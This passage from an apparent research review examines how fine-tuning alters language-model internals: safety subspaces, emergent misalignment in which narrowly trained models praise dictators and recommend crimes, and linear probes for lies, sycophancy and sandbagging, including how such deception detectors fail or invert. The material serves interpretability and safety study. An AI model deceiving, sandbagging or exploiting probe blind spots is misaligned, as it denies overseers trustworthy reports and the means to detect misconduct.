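They added only one part back to the aligned model. If the subspace were specific to safety, the parallel part should keep the effects of harmful training but not those of maths training. The table shows results for k equal to half the available dimensions, with a random subspace of the same size as a control. Harmfulness scores range from 1 to 5.

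| Model | Maths: before → full update | Maths: parallel | Maths: random | Harmfulness: before → full update | Harmfulness: parallel | Harmfulness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
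| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The alignment subspace kept more of both the maths gain and the increase in harmfulness than the random one did. In Llama 2, it kept 60% of the maths gain and 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 50% and 25% for the random one. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment subspace contains directions in which any update has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do. But its advantage over the random subspace was larger for harmfulness in four of the five models, so it may contain somewhat more of what harmful training changes. Filtering out updates in this subspace would still remove useful learning too.

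To test filtering directly, researchers trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then kept only the part of the update orthogonal to the alignment subspace. Removing more of this subspace reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. The main results also held for subspaces from models trained only for safety, including one trained with DPO.

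### What subspace overlap can miss

Some other subspace might still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If Q and R are bases for two subspaces with k and m dimensions, the overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

where ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries of QᵀR. For subspaces of equal dimension, this is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The floor and wall of a room have angles of 0° and 90°, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two random planes in a room would have an average overlap of 2/3, which is why the measure needs a random baseline.

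All the updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. Alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear in both updates. But in the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Those two updates start from the same weights, which might increase their overlap regardless of the training data. The shared starting point can't explain the result for the safety-trained models, where the useful update overlapped most with the original safety update.

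The researchers also compared activations on maths prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This is weak evidence against a refusal direction, because overlap compares the directions that activations span, not their positions along those directions. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful and harmless activations both span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, but a threshold along one direction still separates them without error.

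### Control, exclusive use and protection

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their results are compatible with activation steering. Steering experiments show that refusal is highly sensitive to certain directions at particular layers of a particular model. Ponkshe and colleagues call this local controllability. Refusal can be sensitive to those directions even if they also represent things other than safety or change after more training.

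Arditi and colleagues provide strong evidence that a direction can control refusal, since they removed and induced refusal by changing one component of the activation. Ponkshe and colleagues tested much larger subspaces. Even their smallest, at 1% of the available dimensions, would have about 40 directions in a matrix 4,096 wide. A failure to separate safety at that scale isn't evidence against a single controlling direction in the activations.

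It is less certain whether models use that direction only for refusal. Ablating it in ordinary chat models had little effect on most general abilities, which suggests it is fairly specific to refusal. But strong constraints reduced task performance in both RefusalGuard and ProCon, so at least some useful learning involves movement along the protected directions.

Protecting the refusal direction could preserve safety even if other tasks also use it, but reduce performance on those tasks. Protection could also fail even if the direction were used only for refusal, because a later layer might respond less strongly to the same refusal signal, or a stronger tendency to comply might override it, as in the model that Guo and colleagues examined. Freezing the weights that write along the direction isn't enough either. If training elsewhere in the model halves the input to a frozen linear layer,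 that layer will write half as much along the direction.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why a fixed constraint on weight updates could fail. Even if the first updates avoid every safety-sensitive direction, the curvature of the task loss can bend later ones towards them. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so at least as fast as t⁴ early in training.

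The theory assumes that the task and safety are coupled through curvature, so it doesn't show how often such coupling occurs. It also concerns directions in the weights, while RefusalGuard and ProCon penalise movement in the activations during some or all of training. But both methods use the original model to define which directions to protect, so if fine-tuning creates a new way to comply that bypasses those directions, the penalty may not detect it.

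## Does narrow fine-tuning on harmful data create a general misalignment direction?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, but fine-tuning on harmful data about one narrow subject can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The trained model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of refusal because it affects a much wider range of prompts than just harmful requests.

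The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the rates for two other models as about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the answers seems to matter more than the code.

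A single internal feature could explain this. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of authors, so a model may have a direction that represents malicious or reckless ones. Strengthening that direction would be an easy way to lower the loss, because it would make every insecure answer in the training data more likely, but it would also change the model's answers on every other topic. Alternatively, training might push activations along many directions that help with the narrow task, some of which happen to affect other behaviour. If the first explanation is right, the direction should exist before fine-tuning, and training on different kinds of harmful data should move activations along it.

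### Do different datasets produce the same direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction in a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B as the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model made it misaligned. Ablating it made the fine-tuned model and two others trained from that chat model more aligned. They also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

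Nadaf compared three versions of the same 14B model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. The comparison with random adapters can't show how much of the similarity comes from misalignment, because all three datasets consist of advice and may have changed the model's style in the same way.

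Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap in Qwen 2.5 32B. They computed directions from misaligned and aligned answers after training the model on code, medical, financial or sports data, then rescaled the activation space so that high-variance dimensions would not dominate. The cosines between directions from different datasets ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated training runs on the code data. Rescaling lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

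Their ablation results also suggest that the directions are separate. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but ablating the direction from the code data did not remove the behaviour. This seems to conflict with the transfer that Soligo and colleagues found. The code direction came from a different training method as well as different data, which may explain part of the disagreement.

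Different directions can still come from some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) ranked the attention heads in medical, financial and sports fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 3B by how far each head moved activations towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for every version. Replacing the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical version, 51% to 13% in the financial one and 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect, though the test used only nine prompts.

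### Rank-one adapters

In a rank-one adapter, the smallest form of LoRA, the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two vectors, a and b, so an input x gives the output

W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

The adapter always adds a multiple of b, and the input determines which multiple. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, the adapter can directly change the residual stream only along b.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix, so a one-dimensional change at one point in the network is enough to cause it. This doesn't show that fine-tuning normally makes such a change, because a rank-one adapter can't make any other kind. Later layers can also turn a shift along the adapter's single output direction into changes in many other directions.

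Drake and Eberstadt varied the number of parameters that training could change. After fine-tuning on insecure code, their 32B chat model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with rank-one adapters, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.1% when they trained all the weights. The cosine between the overall change in activations and the misalignment direction fell from 0.17 at rank one to 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. Even at rank one, only about 3% of the change's squared length lay along that direction.

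They suggest that a small adapter strengthens an existing persona because the adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. However, this pattern did not appear in their 7B and 14B models, where misalignment stayed low at every rank. The pattern also depended on the training data. Training on bad medical advice produced about 25% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning.

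### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the feature behind emergent misalignment without assuming what it represented. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. Using 44 open-ended prompts, they measured how much each feature's activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activations rose most.

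The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was named the "toxic persona" because it responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the tests found no misaligned answers.

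But the toxic persona was one of ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, and many of the others concerned sarcasm or fiction. The features' directions were more similar to each other than random directions are, but they were not identical. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

Fine-tuning weakens some features too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, identifies an "assistant persona" feature that is most active where the assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Many of the features that best restored alignment caused only limited misalignment when subtracted from the original model, so losing them is probably not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

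Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected about 30 features per model by their meaning, and about a fifth of these induced misalignment. Random features from the same pool almost never did. The strongest selected feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model, so the largest changes in the geometry are not necessarily the ones that cause misalignment.

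### Persona vectors and steering during training

Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) can be computed without a sparse autoencoder or a misaligned model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and then its opposite. They keep the answers that a judge model confirms as showing the intended behavior. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of answers. Developers can then measure how far fine-tuning shifts a model along the vector, or look for training data likely to cause such a shift.

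Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent unwanted changes by adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning. If the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change to produce it. Removing the vector after training should then leave a model with less of the trait.

The method works only partly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that made them hallucinate or flatter users. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait in 89% to 100% of cases. The table shows the hallucination results with the strongest steering, along with harmful answers on HarmBench.

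| Model | Hallucination with steering | Harmful answers: without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector protected refusal much more than it prevented hallucination. It may overlap with a more general direction that bad training data strengthens. But Tang and colleagues did not compare it with a random vector, which might also have interfered with what the models learned. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on safety, which were good on some benchmarks and bad on others.

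Subtracting a misalignment direction during training can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Random vectors caused no increase. This is probably because training adjusts the weights to compensate for the subtraction, and the adjustment remains when the subtraction stops.

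Nadaf instead removed a small persona subspace from the activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have blocked learning of the narrow task as well as the broader misalignment. Waiting until after training to remove the subspace eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The trained model may have had other ways of producing misaligned answers, or removal at that stage may have been a weaker intervention.

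### Steering with the change itself

A more direct way to test what fine-tuning did is to add the change in activations back to the original model. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests and averaged the difference at each layer:

v = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They added 3v to the original model's activations at selected layers while it read the prompt and began its answer. The table shows how often each model gave coherent harmful answers to requests from StrongREJECT.

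| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original, steered with 3v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm doesn't come from coding data in general. In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning alone did not increase harmful answers on this test, but amplifying the change it made to their activations did. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the activations in a harmful direction, but not far enough to affect behaviour.

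Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but their steering vector was three times the average change from fine-tuning. At its original size, the vector made Qwen 3.5 27B give harmful answers only 0.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The average change at a few layers therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, which may also depend on changes that differ between prompts or occur at other layers. Because StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, the vector may work largely by suppressing refusal.

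They then projected the vector onto subspaces of increasing size. Its effect grew quickly up to about four dimensions and levelled off at ten. This shows how many of the subspace's directions they needed to reconstruct the vector's effect. It doesn't mean that misalignment has ten dimensions, because the full vector is still a single direction at each layer.

### Did the direction exist before fine-tuning?

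Directions for bad behaviour exist in a model long before it is trained on insecure code. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors, including one for evil, from OLMo 3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but could still steer the finished chat model. Drake and Eberstadt found that activations in the 32B base model already distinguished misaligned from aligned answers, with an AUC of about 0.89 (the chance of scoring a random misaligned answer above a random aligned one).

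Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from the 14B chat model before any harmful fine-tuning, by having it read the same answers under instructions that described the speaker as reckless or careful. Adding the subspace to that model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector produced no misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

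However, fine-tuning does more than strengthen an existing direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared a persona vector from their 32B chat model with the direction from a version fine-tuned on insecure code, and found a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.55. Adding the persona vector to the chat model gave 11.5% misaligned answers, but adding the fine-tuned model's direction at the same strength gave none. The fine-tuned model's direction did have a weak effect in the base model. It probably combines a persona that existed before fine-tuning with changes specific to the fine-tuned model.

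The persona's origin in the pretraining data is less clear. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their misalignment features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers a language model wrote from the same material did. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including one pretrained on extra alignment-related text.

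### Larger models and reasoning models

Evidence on model size is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was generally stronger in larger ones. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the training task. But Haseeb and Tahir produced high rates of misalignment in a 3B model by training it on bad advice, so no minimum size holds for every dataset. The form of the training text matters too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once.

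Two studies of larger models suggest that more than one direction is involved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model reduced the rate to 20.8–24.2%, so a direction for a different trait could undo about half of the change. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) prompted Qwen 3 235B to adopt various personas. Its activations for those personas spanned fewer effective dimensions after harmful fine-tuning than before it or after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful training may therefore make the model's personas less distinct as well as favour a bad one.

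Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or bad advice. It became broadly misaligned, even though the rewards were only scores, with no malicious text to imitate. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona". This fits the idea that training draws on personas the model already has, but the evidence comes only from the model's text, because the experiments that measured and steered persona features used GPT-4o.

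## How does fine-tuning change the representation of truth and deception?

Deception is harder to recognise from a model's answer than refusal, because it depends on how the answer relates to what the model represents as true. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have learned the wrong fact. It may represent Canberra as the right answer but agree with a user who has just named Sydney, or play a character who believes it. Or it may be trying to mislead. The statement is false in every case, but it conflicts with what the model represents as true in only some of them, and only the last involves an intent to deceive. A probe trained on one case may not detect the others.

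### What a truth probe may be reading

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, regardless of intention. The default belief is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They asked three models to answer questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether eight earlier probes could detect the falsehoods.

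In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both true and false answers followed the character prompt. In the third, the true answers disobeyed an instruction and the false ones obeyed it. For example, one prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

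| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

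The earlier probes apparently tracked obedience much more than truth when the two conflicted. The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt required the wrong answer, which separates obedience from truth, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its result on the characters is better evidence. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but had an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

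### Five kinds of truth and a sycophantic lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent different kinds of truth in the same way. It used true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical.

They also collected sycophantic lies. They asked the model a multiple-choice science question to establish its own answer, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. If the model switched from its own answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest examples, the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

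In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth had AUCs above 0.95 on that type and worked well on the other four, but their AUCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one type of truth doesn't find it.

Some of these "lies" may be changes of mind. A model that is unsure of its answer has reason to defer to a physics professor, and Llama switched more often when its confidence was low or its first answer was wrong. If it had changed its belief, a factual probe would be right not to flag the new answer. Two findings suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Results were similar when only questions the model had been confident about, or had answered correctly, were kept. A probe trained on sycophantic lies also identified them almost perfectly,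 so the activations still differed between adopted answers and the model's original ones.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labeled true statements in this dataset as lies because such statements violated the user's expectation. A probe trained on this data had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. This is below chance, as one would expect from a probe that detects truth but has learned reversed labels.

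### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity suggested that most of these probes had almost nothing in common, even when they transferred well. The probe for definitional truth had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical statements, although the cosine between the two probes' directions was near zero. Mahalanobis cosine similarity also takes account of how much the activations vary in each direction:

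cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. A probe's score for an activation h is w·h, so w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores. The whole expression is the correlation between those scores on the test data.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The probes give nearly the same scores because the second coordinate barely varies, yet their weights point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −24/26, or −0.92. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. The activations Ying and colleagues studied had 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so the probes' weights could differ along thousands of dimensions with little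 effect on their scores.

Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The fit is close partly by construction, because if a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, another probe will do well roughly to the extent that its scores correlate with the first probe's. The calculation also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, so developers can use it to explain why a probe transfers, but not to predict whether the probe will miss a kind of lie they have never seen.

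### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The factual and sycophancy probes also had more similar directions in the base models than in the chat versions. A 3B Llama showed the same pattern.

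Post-training therefore moved the representations of sycophantic lies and other falsehoods apart. Du and colleagues found that the factual truth direction hardly changes, so most of the movement was probably in the representation of sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether reversing the movement makes a model less sycophantic.

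The result also depends on how the probes are fitted. In two Qwen 2.5 models, the difference between base and chat appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. The examples may also differ between base and chat, because Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic lies from models' own answers. If they did this separately for each version, the base and chat models changed their answers on different questions.

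### General and specific directions

To find out how many directions represent truth, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. This gave five perpendicular directions that each predicted truth across all the datasets. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on insider trading, where a model lies about an illegal trade. They next removed three directions shared by the four non-ethical types of truth and six shared by definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Probes then trained on a single dataset still worked on that dataset but were close to chance on the others.

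A second test used LEACE, which removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict a label. Removing the information about one type of truth left probes for the other types just as accurate on their own data, but these probes now transferred to some types of truth and failed completely on others. Different types of truth therefore seem to share overlapping sets of directions. As with refusal, perpendicular directions may be several ways of reading the same mechanism.

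General directions were worse for steering than directions specific to one dataset. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering with dataset-specific directions raised the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5% increase in the ratio. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

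Both effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because most of them came from factual data. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which supports this explanation. A fairer comparison would also measure sycophantic answers.

### Models trained to give false answers

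*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, May 2026) studied what it calls synthetic dishonesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers doesn't require strategic deception, in which a model represents the truth but says something else to achieve a goal. The model could learn the false answers as facts, and the study did not test whether it still represented the true ones.

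In four of the five models, linear probes perfectly separated the two copies' activations within the first three layers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of only 0.73 to 0.84. But a probe that compares two copies can succeed just by identifying which copy produced the activations. Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell them apart with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer.

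Zolfaghari argues that this training fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty direction, because the average cosine between the two was below 0.05. The low cosine shows that the honest and dishonest copies don't differ in the same way as the control copies. It doesn't show that their difference represents honesty, because any two fine-tuned copies would differ along a direction of their own.

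The study also reports effective ranks close to 1 at some layers of Llama and Qwen, but between 60 and 234 throughout the two Gemma models. This difference does not necessarily show that dishonesty is more concentrated in Llama and Qwen, because Zolfaghari computed the ranks from all the activations of both copies, centred together. The ranks therefore also reflect variation in the questions' subjects and wording. A few coordinates with extreme values could also push the rank towards 1. In one layer, 1% of the coordinates held 99.9% of the energy.

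Other tests cast doubt on whether the direction represents dishonesty at all. It transferred almost perfectly to exam questions in four models, but its AUC fell to 0.52–0.59 on reworded versions of the original questions. These results are hard to reconcile, since rewording a question should matter less than replacing it. Steering along the direction had small, inconsistent effects and often made the text repetitive.

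### How a truth probe can invert

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) showed that the data used to train a probe can make the probe score below chance on a model trained to deceive, even if the model has not learned to hide the truth. In the experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

When the user is an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies can't distinguish the two. Jayabahu calls this problem perfect aliasing. With rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for them add up to one.

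Suppose an activation is (2t, a), where t is +1 or −1 for the secret bit and a is +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer. With allies, a = t, so the average activations are (2, 1) for t = +1 and (−2, −1) for t = −1, and the difference in means points along (2, 1). With a rival and t = +1, the activation is (2, −1). Its score along (2, 1) is 4 − 1 = 3, which correctly indicates +1.

Now suppose that training strengthens the representation of the answer, so that activations become (2t, 3a). A probe refitted on allies points along (2, 3). With a rival and t = +1, the activation is (2, −3) and the refitted probe's score is 4 − 9 = −5, which has the wrong sign, although the first coordinate represents the truth exactly as it did before. The old probe still gives the right sign, with a score of 4 − 3 = 1.

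Jayabahu compared probes trained only on allies with probes trained on both allies and rivals. The table shows their AUCs for the true bit at the final layer when the user was a rival. The prompt changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial to prevent probes from reading the output letter.

| Model | How it came to deceive | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
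|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards, but learned to give rivals a constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

On Llama, reward training seemed to invert the probe and instructions did not, but this difference disappeared when Jayabahu compared models from other families that deceived equally reliably. The probe also inverted in a model that was only told to deceive, so inversion isn't a sign of reinforcement learning. The truth remained readable in every case.

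Refitting a probe can make a model's representations appear to change even when its weights stay the same. Jayabahu tested Llama with 14 differently worded instructions and refitted an ally-only probe for each, which gave AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same instructions, including 0.986 on the one where the refitted probe scored 0.080. But fixed probes can also fail when moved to a different task, where one scored as low as 0.282 while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

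These results show that a probe can read the bit, but not that the model believes or uses it. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe could be reading a stored copy. Copying can't explain every result, though. When an instructed Gemma model had to work the bit out from two quantities and a rule, a probe trained on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 at a later layer. But adding the probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The probe trained on both kinds of user also had about twice as many examples. It needed labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying.

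### One direction or a subspace?

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (July 2026) compared probes that use different numbers of dimensions. They trained the probes on fabrications, which directly contradict the facts, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows AUCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The last column shows AUCs for a probe trained on each test set itself, using the activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

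| Kind of lie | One direction | Two-dimensional subspace | After removing directions repeatedly | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

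Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the representation of deception is partly distributed, because removing directions did not eliminate the signal, but the evidence is limited. They report one score for each kind of lie, not how the score falls as they remove more directions, so the result doesn't show how many dimensions the representation has. For three of the four kinds, the original probe scored near or below chance, so there was little useful signal to remove.

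The kind of lie mattered far more than the number of dimensions. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents false denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from ordinary fabrications. The probes may also have been tracking obedience or likelihood, as in von Klinski and colleagues' tests. Safety training encourages a model to withhold dangerous information, so denying that it knows any could look like an ordinary compliant answer.

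Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer better evidence for a subspace. They found the main directions of variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations on role-played lies, then searched for the ones that helped a probe detect other lies. Using only 8 to 15 of these directions instead of all the activations raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929 on false reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The same number of directions chosen for their high variance did much worse on both.

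Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples of the new lies to choose the directions, so a developer could not count on matching their AUCs on an unknown kind of lie. They also did not ablate the directions, so it is unclear how many the model uses when it lies.

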